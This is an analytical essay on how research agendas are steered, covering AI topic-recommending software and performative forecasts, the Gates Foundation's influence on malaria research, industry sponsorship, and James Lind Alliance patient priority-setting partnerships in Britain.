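Developers can demonstrate acceleration and expansion by pointing to a discovery, as Google's team did with the leukaemia drugs. Foreclosure is much harder to detect because a study that was never done, like the silicosis specialist's, leaves no published record.

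### When scientists make a forecast come true

A performative prediction changes what it predicts because people act on the prediction. In Khosrowi's example, an economic model forecasts trouble at a bank, and customers cause that trouble by withdrawing their money in response. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. For example, a scientist may avoid a topic at the top of a public list because rivals will see it too.

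Developers usually test forecasting programs on old papers, whose authors could not have seen the forecasts. Good results suggest that the program has learned something about how scientists choose topics. Once scientists start reading its forecasts, accuracy also reflects how closely they follow the forecasts.

Suppose an AI system lists 100 topics that it predicts lung laboratories will take up within a year. In tests on old papers, 30% of such forecasts came true. The lung programme sends the list to every laboratory, and a year later laboratories are studying 60 of the topics. The system's accuracy has risen from 30% to 60%, although nobody has improved it. Laboratories would have studied 30 of the topics anyway, and 30 laboratories dropped their own plans and each took up one of the others.

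Now suppose that we could somehow know which questions were worthwhile:

| | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 topics taken up because of the list | 6 (expansion) | 24 (misdirection) |
| 30 plans dropped to make room | 15 (foreclosure) | 15 (prevention) |

The laboratories have gained six worthwhile studies and lost 15, a net loss of nine. The company selling the program can still truthfully advertise that its accuracy has doubled. If 24 of the 30 new topics had been worthwhile instead of six, the laboratories would have had a net gain of nine, and accuracy would still have been 60%. A funder therefore can't tell from the accuracy figure whether the program is helping.

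### From "likely to be studied" to "worth studying"

A program that learns from published papers learns to predict which research gets done, and that depends partly on money, connections and fashion. If two famous institutes often work together, an accurate program will predict that they will combine their topics, whether or not the combination has merit. It may rank silicosis low because few groups have grants to study it. A funder who takes the low rank as a sign of low merit will then neglect silicosis because it was neglected before.

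Khosrowi calls this step a naturalistic fallacy, which infers what ought to happen from what does happen. He accuses developers of conflating prediction with recommendation. One of his examples is a 2023 paper by Krenn and colleagues, who called predicting what scientists will work on a "first crucial step" towards suggesting high-impact topics. His criticism is a little harsh, because calling prediction a first step leaves room for a later step that justifies the recommendations, though someone still has to supply it.

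SciMuse provides some evidence for his concern. Experts gave ideas built from concept pairs that a model expected to be highly cited an average interest rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for ideas from random pairs. The gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the study found no sign that choosing pairs by predicted citations made ideas more interesting. Gu and Krenn also found that well-cited concepts tended to raise an idea's predicted citations and lower its rating. Citations and expert interest are both obvious stand-ins for merit, and a developer's choice between them will change the ranking.

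Khosrowi sets three conditions for a good recommendation. People must know which values it promotes, the research community must accept them, and following the recommendation must promote those values. He thinks current systems fail the first condition.

People could set the values and let the software rank questions accordingly, but Khosrowi doubts that the work divides so neatly. Scientists often discover what they value during the research, the scores may contain other values that nobody noticed, and people in a hurry to publish may skip reflecting on their values. He accepts that the co-scientist goes some way towards this arrangement, because its users describe their goals in detail. A programme could probably account for values discovered during the research by reviewing its weights every year. Hidden values are harder to correct, since a ministry can't revise a preference it doesn't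 know about.

A defender of these systems could answer that people cause the same problems. A grant panel that expects a topic to flourish will fund it, which helps it flourish. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads a single flaw across many decisions and makes it more uniform. His reply is convincing if most laboratories come to rely on a few systems, but he concedes that it's unclear whether scientists will adopt them widely.

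### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

The largest body of evidence concerns AI tools in general. The narrowing that Bisht and colleagues cite comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026), which analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

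Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It scored 0.875 out of 1 against human experts' answers on F1, a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

A second model turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, in which papers on similar subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how far each batch spread. For papers at points p₁ to pₙ:

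- centre: c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- knowledge extent: the largest distance between c and any paper in the batch

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also clustered more tightly around certain problems. Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were gathering around popular results without building much on each other's work.

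However, scientists who used AI published more and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. A young researcher would therefore have good reason to use AI even if its widespread use narrowed the field.

The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole has lost 4.63% of its topics, which would be surprising when AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. The extent also depends on the single most distant paper in each batch, but the clustering measure doesn't, and its result is in the same direction. However, the papers citing an AI paper covered about 3.5% more ground, on average, than those citing a non-AI paper.

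The comparison also doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing, because scientists weren't randomly assigned to use AI. A geneticist with a huge dataset may use AI because of the data and study a crowded topic for the same reason. AI spread most where data were plentiful, and a topic's funding priority made almost no difference, which fits this explanation. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers when measuring productivity, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Better evidence might come from following scientists who gained access to the same tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their topics.

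Most of the papers also used AI to analyse data, for instance to classify images, and probably few if any of their topics came from a program that recommends questions. The study shows that the use of a popular tool can be associated with narrower research, but it doesn't measure how SciMuse or the co-scientist would affect the range of topics studied.

### Telescopes that can't go back

Software that ranks what to study is already more established in astronomy. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's sky survey will produce about 10 million alerts a night, each marking a change in the sky, according to *Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy* (Bom, Mahabal and colleagues, 2026). Other telescopes can take a detailed spectrum of only a small fraction of the objects flagged. Astronomers can't read that many alerts, so software has to sort them.

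Suppose the software gives a new point of light a 60% chance of being a Type Ia supernova, a kind of exploding star that astronomers know well and use to measure cosmic distances, but it could also be a rarer explosion. That probability alone isn't enough to decide whether to point a large telescope at it. Waiting may do little harm if it is a Type Ia, but if it is a rare explosion, astronomers will miss their only chance to record its early colours before they change. Someone has to decide how much that loss matters compared with the other targets the telescope could observe.

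A team that studies the expansion of the universe will write rules that favour Type Ia supernovae. Bom and colleagues warn that unusual objects may then get low priority unless someone adds software that searches for anomalies. This can happen even if the team has no wish to hinder other research. Its choices can also affect later software, because developers train it on objects whose identity astronomers have confirmed through follow-up observations. Rare explosions that nobody followed up will be missing from the training data.

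Bom and colleagues don't report how many discoveries have been missed because of such rules, so the size of the problem is unknown. But it's hard to dispute that the rules can cause missed discoveries. Unlike a chemist, who can ignore SciMuse's top-ranked idea and return to another one next year, an astronomer can't go back to an explosion that has faded.

Bom and colleagues want each system to log what it did and which objective it was serving. They want other scientists to be able to inspect and contest the rules, people to be able to override them, and institutions outside the richest countries to help write them. They also expect research groups with different interests to correct some of one another's biases. That will work only if those groups can afford to run their own systems, and Bom and colleagues fear that the cost of computing and engineering will concentrate influence in a few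 institutions.

### Systems that look for neglected questions

The best reply to these worries is that developers can build a system to look for what everyone else is missing. Sourati and Evans proposed one in 2023 for materials science and medicine. As Khosrowi describes it, their program records which researchers have worked on which materials and properties, and who has collaborated with whom. If a researcher knows a drug and a former colleague knows a disease, one of them will probably think of testing the drug on the disease, but people may never think of it if no chain of colleagues connects the drug to the disease.

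The program can therefore estimate how likely scientists are to find a connection without help. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) describes a setting called expert density that uses this estimate. At one end, the program suggests connections that many experts are well placed to explore soon. At the other, it suggests what Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses, which experts are unlikely to reach on their own. Sourati and Evans claim that these hypotheses also outperform published discoveries.

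James Evans also co-wrote the study of 41.3 million papers, and his research group sees such systems as part of the remedy. *The Thrill of Surprise*, from the University of Chicago, predicts that local incentives will keep pushing scientists to optimise what they already know unless someone intervenes. It calls for AI "tuned to surprise" that also gives scientists new ways to observe nature.

This reply shows that AI need not narrow research, since the same data can support a list of crowded topics or a list of gaps, depending on the setting. But choosing among the gaps still requires a standard of merit, because scientists have neglected plenty of questions for good reason. As Khosrowi notes, a connection isn't worth studying just because nobody would otherwise study it.

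The program also looks for only one kind of neglected idea, the kind that no group of experts is in a position to think of. The silicosis question doesn't qualify, because lung specialists can easily think of testing an old drug but have trouble finding anyone to pay for it. To find questions like that, a developer would have to add the number of patients, the cost of a trial and the lack of a commercial sponsor to the score.

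### A trial of the recommenders

Khosrowi asks for simulations and experiments on how recommendations affect research, and a randomised trial would be the most direct test. For example, organisers could randomly assign 60 participating universities to three groups of 20. The first group would get no recommender, the second would get one that forecasts citations, and the third would get one that looks for neglected questions. The trial should assign whole universities rather than individual researchers, since colleagues would share their recommendations.

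Before the trial starts, every laboratory writes down what it plans to study over the next three years. The organisers define a neglected question in advance, for instance as one that fewer than five laboratories worldwide are studying. A panel of scientists, doctors and patients judges which of the planned and recommended questions are worthwhile, without knowing where they came from.

Suppose that, after three years, laboratories without a recommender have studied 10 neglected questions, six of them worthwhile. If laboratories using the gap-seeking system have studied 25, 15 of them worthwhile, and have abandoned no more of their good plans than the others, Sourati and Evans have a strong case. If only six of the 25 are worthwhile, the system has found more neglected questions but no more worthwhile ones. The organisers would also need to follow the results for longer, because a panel's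 early judgement of what is worthwhile could be wrong.

A funder could run a cheaper test by publishing a random half of a program's forecasts and keeping the rest secret. In the earlier example, laboratories might take up 30 of the 50 published topics and 15 of the 50 secret ones, which would show that much of the program's success came from its influence. The result would overstate that influence somewhat if laboratories passed over secret topics they would otherwise have studied to work on published ones. The funder would still need the panel to judge merit, which this test doesn't measure.

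### Steering without a culprit

This can happen even if no institution wants to redirect research. Suppose two lung topics are equally worthwhile, but one has 51 published papers and the other has 49. Laboratories run 100 studies a year. They choose 80 themselves, split equally between the topics, and for the other 20 they follow a recommender that always suggests the topic with more papers. The first topic gets 60 studies a year and the second gets 40. If each study produces a paper, the totals after ten years are 651 and 449, and a funder looking at the record would probably conclude that scientists find the first topic more promising.

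Everyone in this story acted reasonably. The developer counted papers because they are easy to count, and the scientists took advice that seemed likely to help their careers. Shared models can have a similar effect even without a list. In two of Fujimura's development runs, the same model, given similar instructions, proposed seven closely matching pairs of questions, although neither run could see the other's work.

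The losing topic's researchers have a real complaint, but it isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because no narrow group diverted the agenda on purpose. It could become capture if the recommender's owner discovered that the ranking favours topics that need a lot of computing, which the owner also sells, and kept it for that reason. An outsider would see the same lists in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator would need a record of who set the score, when they learned of its effect and why they left it alone. The decision logs that Bom and colleagues want for telescopes would supply part of that record, but the owner's reasons would have to come from its own emails and minutes.

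## The Gates Foundation and malaria: when one funder dominates a field

In February 2008, malaria researchers got a rare look at an internal document about how a funder steers research. The New York Times had obtained a memo in which Arata Kochi, malaria chief at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained to the organisation's director general about the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, a charity that had put $1.2 billion into fighting malaria since 2000. The foundation had no drug to sell and wanted to end the disease, so malaria is a good case for asking whether a funder's good intentions are enough to keep a research agenda open.

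### Kochi's memo

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because each scientist's research funding depended on that of others in the group. He thought this damaged peer review, since each had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others" (memo quoted in *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*). He also feared that the foundation's dominance would stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He accused it of pushing its favoured research as the basis for health recommendations, which could deprive the WHO of its role in making policy.

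The worry about reviewers is partly arithmetic. Suppose ten specialists can judge a new malaria drug, and eight of them work on programmes with the same funder. An editor who picks three reviewers at random will always get at least one of the eight, and will get two or more 93% of the time. Criticism can become milder even if all the reviewers are honest.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that the foundation encouraged a lot of external review. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that the foundation also denied holding any researcher captive. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo gave the view of one department and that the WHO had good relations with the foundation. The WHO was not a neutral party, since the foundation had by then awarded it $336 million in grants.

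Kochi wasn't neutral either, because he was defending his own department's authority. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) also relays a charge by the blog Aid Watch that he had rushed to the press with a dubious report that child deaths from malaria had fallen by 50–60% in three African countries. This is a reason to check his claims about the foundation, but it doesn't make his point about linked funding wrong.

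### A large share of a small field

In the late 1990s the world spent only about $84 million a year on malaria research, so a rich new funder could quickly become important. *Malaria research and development*, a survey of 2004 spending, counted $323 million, 49% of it from the Gates Foundation and one American government institute. The foundation and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave half of the total in 2007–2009, according to an article by Axt for SciDev.Net. Mary Moran, whose organisation Policy Cures tracked this funding, called it "a risky situation" because the field could lose much of its money if either donor changed focus.

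The foundation is still a major funder of malaria research, but not the largest. *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally* (Wanyoike, 2025) reports that the NIH led in 2024 with $197.3 million, so the foundation gave less than that. In 2023 the foundation supplied 83% of philanthropic funding for research on neglected diseases, a group that includes malaria and tuberculosis, but governments supplied 63% of all funding (Impact Global Health, *Smart Decisions*, 2025). Companies supplied part of the remaining 37%, so the foundation's share of the total was less than 31% (83% of 37%).

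The foundation also funds the survey behind these figures, as Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025) acknowledges. Anyone measuring the foundation's dominance therefore has to rely on work it funded, though that is no reason to reject the figures.

### A treatment the WHO wouldn't hurry

The best evidence on Kochi's complaint about policy comes from a dispute over a treatment for babies. In 2001 a trial in Tanzania found that giving infants a malaria drug at routine vaccination visits, whether or not they were infected, cut episodes of malaria by 59%. Researchers formed a consortium in 2003 to test the treatment elsewhere. *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy* (Oliveira Cruz and Walt, 2012) describes how the foundation both paid for the consortium and belonged to it. WHO staff were also members, and the consortium had an office inside the WHO to prepare its evidence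 for the WHO's expert committees. The consortium hoped the WHO would recommend the treatment by the end of 2005.

The review took much longer:

1. In October 2006 a WHO expert group recommended the treatment.
2. Early in 2007 two trials in Ghana reported severe reactions to the drug. The WHO cancelled its final review meeting and called the experts back.
3. In mid-2007 the foundation commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine.
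4. In October 2007 the WHO's experts withdrew their recommendation because of doubts about safety, dosing and drug resistance.
5. In mid-2008 the Institute of Medicine judged the treatment worthy of further investment.
6. In April 2009, with more data, the WHO's experts recommended it for areas with moderate to high transmission.

*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) draws on interviews with 29 people from the foundation, the WHO, its advisory committees and the research teams. Several thought the outside review was irritating at best and undermined the WHO at worst, and suggested that it had no effect on the WHO's decision. Many in the consortium saw the foundation's pressure differently, telling Oliveira Cruz and Walt that the WHO's process was opaque and stalled, and that its malaria director had too much influence over it. But some researchers worried that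 colleagues wouldn't disagree openly with a funder that supported other work at their institutions.

Trials backed by the foundation's money did not make the treatment look better than other trials did. Of the four trials where the consortium was a main funder, three found that the treatment cut malaria episodes by 20.8%, 22.6% and 25.7%, and the fourth found no benefit. Three trials funded mainly with British or German public money found reductions of 20.7% to 32.4%. The comparison is rough because malaria and drug resistance vary from place to place, but it counts against the idea that the group was protecting a treatment it favoured.

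However, the two trials that reported the severe reactions depended mainly on German public money. Foundation-funded researchers might well have found the same problem later, but a second funder helped reveal it in time. The WHO's caution also looks reasonable in hindsight. When health workers used the treatment in five districts of southern Tanzania, an evaluation found no effect on child survival.

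The foundation also funded studies of a similar treatment for children under five, who take the drugs monthly during the malaria season. The researchers on these studies did not form a consortium to campaign for it. WHO staff advised them without joining them, and a new committee with known members and clear terms of reference reviewed the evidence in February 2012. The WHO recommended the treatment the next month, and many of the people D'Souza and Parkhurst interviewed admired the process. The committee's design can't be the only reason it went well, because the results were also much stronger, with a 75% reduction in malaria across the trials compared with 30% for the infant treatment. Still, the case suggests that a dominant funder can pay for research without also helping to judge it.

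### Eradication becomes the goal

The foundation had more success in changing the goal of malaria research. At a malaria conference it convened in 2007, Melinda Gates called for eradication, the permanent end of malaria everywhere. Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009) said she had single-handedly committed the world to this goal. Richard Feachem of the University of California, San Francisco, called her call "a shock to the system", according to Pambazuka News' *Africa* (2010). Earlier campaigns had failed so publicly that specialists had avoided the word "eradication" for decades.

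The choice of goal affects which research looks useful. Suppose bed nets and drugs could prevent 90% of malaria deaths. A health ministry that wants to control the disease would spend its money distributing them, but one that wants to eradicate it would also need a way to stop the remaining infections, which may require new science. The Gates Foundation has given $75 million to Target Malaria, a project that is developing genetically engineered mosquitoes. According to *Regulation of genetically engineered (GE) mosquitoes as a public health tool*, by 2016 the foundation reportedly no longer believed that anyone could wipe out malaria without a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population.

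The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reported that few specialists expected malaria to disappear within decades, and that Kochi wanted donors to spend more on nets. Yet the WHO's own strategy for 2016–2030 aims to accelerate progress towards elimination, which means ending transmission country by country. The foundation very probably helped bring about that change of goal. How much the new goal changed research is less clear without a count of projects by topic before and after 2007.

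### McCoy's count of the grants

David McCoy, a public health researcher at University College London, and his colleagues used the foundation's websites to list every global health grant it made from January 1998 to December 2007. They found 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009, *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*). Twenty organisations received 65% of the money.

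International bodies such as the WHO and the vaccine alliance GAVI received 40%. Of the rest, 82% went to recipients in the United States, 13% to Europe and other rich countries, and 5% to low- and middle-income countries. The foundation spent 13.7% of the total, or about $1.2 billion, on malaria, including delivering treatments as well as research. PATH, a nonprofit in the foundation's home city of Seattle, received $949 million. McCoy and colleagues asked whether such an organisation was still independent or had become the foundation's agent.

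They also wrote that most grants seemed to be made through personal networks rather than open peer review. In the programme's early years, for example, three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year, according to Walgate's *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health*. One grant, of $40 million for malaria work at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, was twenty times what the school would normally have called a large grant.

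Malaria researchers with foundation grants objected in a letter to The Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They wrote that reviewers had examined their proposals rigorously, and that McCoy's team had counted only the first recipient of each grant, whereas in six malaria programmes they worked on, most of the money was passed on to developing countries. McCoy and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in the count in their paper, and it considerably weakens their figures on geography. The letter's point about review is less persuasive, because rigorous review of a proposal doesn't show how the foundation decided which subjects to fund or whom to invite. The researchers also belonged to the group whose independence Kochi had questioned.

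### Do good results make up for weak accountability?

The foundation has a strong record. In 2005 it gave PATH $107.6 million to develop the RTS,S malaria vaccine, which the WHO recommended for children in 2021. By 2007 it had also awarded $202 million to Medicines for Malaria Venture, a partnership that develops drugs. According to GHTC's *A year in review*, the partnership and the drug company Novartis reported in November 2025 that a new drug, GanLum, was highly effective in a late-stage trial, even against resistant malaria. GanLum can also block transmission, but it still needed approval at the time.

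The burden of malaria has fallen a lot since 2000. Bengtsson, Renda and Souto (2025), in a policy paper that the Gates Foundation funded, attribute the decline to greater spending, wider use of proven methods and political commitment. Governments and other donors also deserve credit, but the foundation helped to roughly triple research spending, so much of its money probably added to the field's total funding.

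These results are a good reason to welcome the money, but they are weaker evidence that the foundation chose well. Suppose its programme saves 100,000 lives, while one designed with African health ministries would have saved 120,000. The foundation has then done enormous good, but 20,000 people have died because it did not consult the ministries. The joint programme might equally have saved only 60,000. We can't tell which from a list of successes, because it leaves out the research that nobody funded.

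McCoy and colleagues suspected that the foundation favoured technology too much. It spent 37% of its global health money on research, mostly for vaccines and similar products, while poverty or weak health systems kept many existing treatments from the people who needed them. They also presented the counterarguments that 42% went to delivering care or supplying medicines and that governments are responsible for health systems.

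A harder problem is how to correct the foundation when it is wrong. McCoy told the Associated Press that there was no real mechanism for holding its influence to public account, as reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Research Study Raises Questions About Gates Foundation's Health Grants*. A critic in the same article dismissed him as an activist opposed to private involvement in health, but patients can't vote the foundation's trustees out. The foundation does have conflict-of-interest rules. Employees who hold a post with a grantee should disclose it and stay out of the decision, according to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, though if that is impossible a manager can approve the arrangement in writing. These rules limit personal favouritism, but they don't help someone who thinks the foundation's priorities are mistaken.

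Good results therefore can't fully replace accountability, especially when a funder wants to influence public policy as well as pay for research. The WHO's power to delay the infant treatment was valuable even though its experts eventually approved it.

### When the sponsor has something to sell

Commercial sponsors have a more obvious reason to steer research. In a 2018 scoping review, Alice Fabbri and colleagues mapped the existing studies on industry funding and research agendas. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a paper on alcohol-industry funding early in researchers' careers, cites the review as evidence that industry funding can move entire fields towards topics that serve commercial interests over public health.

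Another study by Fabbri and colleagues shows how this can happen. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the food-industry projects they examined focused on lack of physical activity and only 10% on highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies were sound, the public would still hear more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

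The evidence that sponsors change what independent academics study is more mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier investigations reached opposite conclusions, and that most relied on case studies or on asking researchers, who may not notice the influence. A list of sponsored projects shows what a company likes to fund, but showing that the company changed the field also requires knowing what the same researchers would otherwise have studied.

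### The same mechanisms in AI research

Malaria research suggests four ways a dominant funder can gain influence beyond the projects it pays for. Some of them have parallels in the 2026 events in mathematics.

| Mechanism | Malaria | AI research in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | Kochi alleged that linked funding weakened peer review | No documented counterpart in the mathematics case |
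| Dependent careers | Researchers feared that colleagues wouldn't disagree openly | Researchers depend on companies for access to the strongest models |
| Payments to advisers, critics and interpreters | The foundation funded the WHO and belonged to a consortium with its staff | Anthropic pays mathematicians to write up its models' solutions |
| Control of the evidence | The foundation funds the main survey of research spending | OpenAI holds the full record of the 4,000 problems it set |

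Dependence on a dominant funder has the closest counterpart in AI-directed research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how the data, computing and engineering talent for AI research have moved into private laboratories, leaving universities less able to reproduce or contest the systems they use. A malaria laboratory that lost its foundation grant could still apply to the NIH, but a mathematician who loses access to the best model may find that only one other company has anything comparable. Researchers who depend on OpenAI's models could also come to depend on grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

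Dependence doesn't always silence people, though. AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, has publicly criticised the companies' methods. The companies also make their grants for access through the Simons Foundation, which puts some distance between them and the researchers who benefit.

Shared reviewers would be the hardest of the four to detect, because an investigator would have to compare the members of grant panels and conference committees with a list of everyone who receives money, computing credits or special access from each company. McCoy's team could count the foundation's grants because the foundation had published them online. No one could do a similar count for AI companies unless they published their gifts of computing and access too.

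### Did the foundation capture malaria research?

Dominance alone does not meet the test for capture that Carpenter and Moss proposed, although Kochi's allegations sound like capture. The first part of the test is to define the public interest, which is easy here because almost everyone agrees that malaria research should serve the people who get malaria.

The evidence is weakest for the second part, a lasting shift away from their interests. The move to eradication was a real shift, and money spent on engineered mosquitoes can't also buy nets. But if eradication succeeds, patients would gain more from it than from anything else. Total spending also rose so much that research on nets may have grown too. Settling the question would require figures for malaria research spending by topic before and after 2000, and a record of what researchers and health ministries in the affected countries wanted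 at the time.

The foundation openly tried to speed up a WHO decision on a treatment it had paid to test. Some of the people Oliveira Cruz and Walt interviewed thought it wanted a return on its investment, which would count as a narrow interest even without profit. Others thought it was impatient to get a promising treatment to babies. It may have had both motives, and the WHO's experts withdrew their recommendation anyway.

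On this evidence, the foundation dominated malaria research and changed its declared goal, but nobody has shown that it captured the field. Kochi's charge about reviewers remains open. Testing it would require both a record of grants, which McCoy and colleagues offered to any investigator who asked, and the names of the people who reviewed malaria papers and proposals in those years, which journals and funders usually keep confidential.

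## Patients and the public as agenda setters in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain and the Netherlands have tried asking people outside research what scientists should study. In Britain, patients, carers and health professionals agree on ten questions about a single condition. In the Netherlands, anyone could submit a question for a national research agenda.

### From 1,299 questions to ten

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2003, helps patients, carers and health professionals choose research questions together in "priority setting partnerships". It has supported more than 200 of these partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026). *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (2024) explains that each partnership raises its own money, which can't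 come from commercial sources.

Two charities started a partnership on children's cancer in 2019. Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues (2023), in *Research priorities for children's cancer*, describe how it worked:

1. Steering group: five parents, one adult survivor, 16 professionals and three charity representatives oversaw the project, with a neutral chair from the alliance.
2. Survey: 488 people submitted 1,299 questions in the four months to January 2021. About 60% were parents, relatives or friends, 30% were professionals and 10% were patients or survivors.
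3. Merging: two researchers sorted the questions by theme and the steering group checked their work. Together they removed 139 questions as out of scope and merged the rest into 108.
4. Evidence check: one researcher searched for recent reviews and current studies. Four questions already had answers and other researchers were studying three more, which left 101.
5. Interim ranking: 327 people each chose up to 15 of the 101 questions. The steering group took the ten most popular among survivors, among families and friends, and among professionals, which made 21 after overlaps.
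6. Final workshop: 25 people ranked the shortlist in small groups, then met to agree a top ten.

The interim ranking counted the three groups' votes separately, which protected the smallest group. Only 27 voters were patients or survivors, and in a single count the 210 parents, relatives and friends would have outvoted them.

Children took part through their own surveys and a workshop. Eight children aged 8 to 16 attended the workshop and chose five questions. Two were new, so the final workshop had 23 questions to discuss. The children's first choice was how to make hospital a better experience, with better food, internet and toys, and open visiting.

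The adults put "effective and kinder" treatments first and the children's hospital question sixth. They argued longest over tenth place. Two young adults who had survived cancer pressed for a question on chronic fatigue and pain, which they said had a huge effect on their lives and got little recognition. The group voted to move it up from eleventh. A question on emotional support, similar to one of the children's five, moved down because the participants thought a broader question in third place covered it.

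People at the workshop preferred questions that covered several others, would lead to action and would help as many families as possible. They therefore left out, as too specific, a question about Hickman lines, which are tubes that let nurses give drugs and take blood without repeated needles. This makes sense for a list of ten, but a partnership on lung disease would probably drop silicosis for the same reason. The stone-cutters would do better with their own partnership, if they could get it funded.

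### Breathing exercises and drug trials

The alliance's founders suspected that researchers were neglecting what patients wanted. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, checked this with the first 14 partnerships, on conditions from asthma to schizophrenia. The partnerships' priorities mentioned 126 treatments. The team compared these with the treatments in 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that recruited patients in Britain and were on a public register between 2003 and 2012. Crowe and colleagues published corrected figures six months later:

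| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, therapy, exercise, diet, services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The trials were apparently not limited to the 14 conditions, and some of those conditions, such as cleft lip, may offer little scope for drug treatment. The register also misses some research on services and education, as Crowe and colleagues acknowledge. Several of them had worked with the alliance, so they had some stake in the result.

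Even so, Tallon and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2000 for a single condition, osteoarthritis of the knee. Patients and clinicians wanted more research on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease, while the vast majority of published treatment studies tested drugs.

Commercial interest can't explain why non-commercial trials also favoured drugs. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design and that some of the patients' questions never occur to researchers. For example, the asthma partnership gave high priority to breathing exercises. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of lung researchers, said nobody would have identified the enthusiasm for them without the partnership. A randomised trial of the exercises followed.

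How funders invite proposals may also matter. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of British trials from 1980 to 2002. The Medical Research Council and medical charities mostly waited for researchers to propose trials, and funded mainly drug trials, mostly on cancer and heart disease. Government health departments mostly chose the questions first, and their trials covered many more treatments and conditions. The funders had different jobs, which may explain part of the difference, but a funder that only waits for proposals will largely get the questions researchers already have.

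### What happened to the lists

After the workshop, a partnership has to persuade someone to pay for the research. In the dissertation *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, Tatum followed 525 top-ten questions and found that 17% had led to funded research. The share rises to 45% if it includes other outcomes, such as a written brief for a future study. Questions near the top of a list did better, as did those that specified the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. These figures don't show how much difference the lists made, because some of the studies might have gone ahead without them.

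Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. None of them reported a researcher changing plans to take up a priority, or dropping a project because it wasn't on a list. Researchers tended to cite a partnership's top ten priorities to support studies they already planned. The sample was small, but the two interviewers had long experience of supporting partnerships, so they were unlikely to have been looking for this result.

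Some charities did act on their lists. Parkinson's UK, for instance, joined other charities to invite research on incontinence, which several partnerships had ranked highly. Other attempts failed for practical reasons. One funder invited proposals on a priority without consulting the partnership, and worded the invitation so badly that nobody could write a suitable proposal.

The children's cancer list has had the most thorough check. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) collected details of 452 British studies from 30 funders, worth nearly £113 million in total. They matched each study to one or more of the 23 questions from the final workshop.

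| Question | Rank | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective and kinder treatments | 1 | 365 | £94.2 million |
| Why children develop cancer, and prevention | 2 | 73 | £16.6 million |
| Psychological, practical and financial support | 3 | 8 | £0.7 million |
| A better experience in hospital | 6 | 0 | £0 |
| Chronic fatigue and pain after treatment | 10 | 8 | £2.0 million |

Five of the 23 questions had no funding, including the children's first choice. Hospitals don't need research grants to serve better food, which partly excuses the funders, but a study could help hospitals find out, say, whether open visiting makes children less anxious. Bish and colleagues may have missed relevant work because they looked only for research on childhood cancer, and a study of sick children in general might have answered the children's question.

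The £94.2 million for the first question doesn't show that the list changed anything, because Bish and colleagues counted grants from January 2020 onwards and the workshop didn't meet until November 2022. The question is also so broad that almost any work on a new cancer drug fits it. Of the 365 studies, 85% were still at the pre-clinical stage, before trials in patients. Every one of the 452 studies matched at least one of the 23 questions, so the funders could claim that all their research served the public's priorities without having changed any of it.

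Bish and colleagues also describe a meeting with 16 funders after the partnership had finished. The research the funders thought they were funding largely matched the research they thought they should fund. Research on life in hospital will go unfunded if each funder assumes that another will pay for it.

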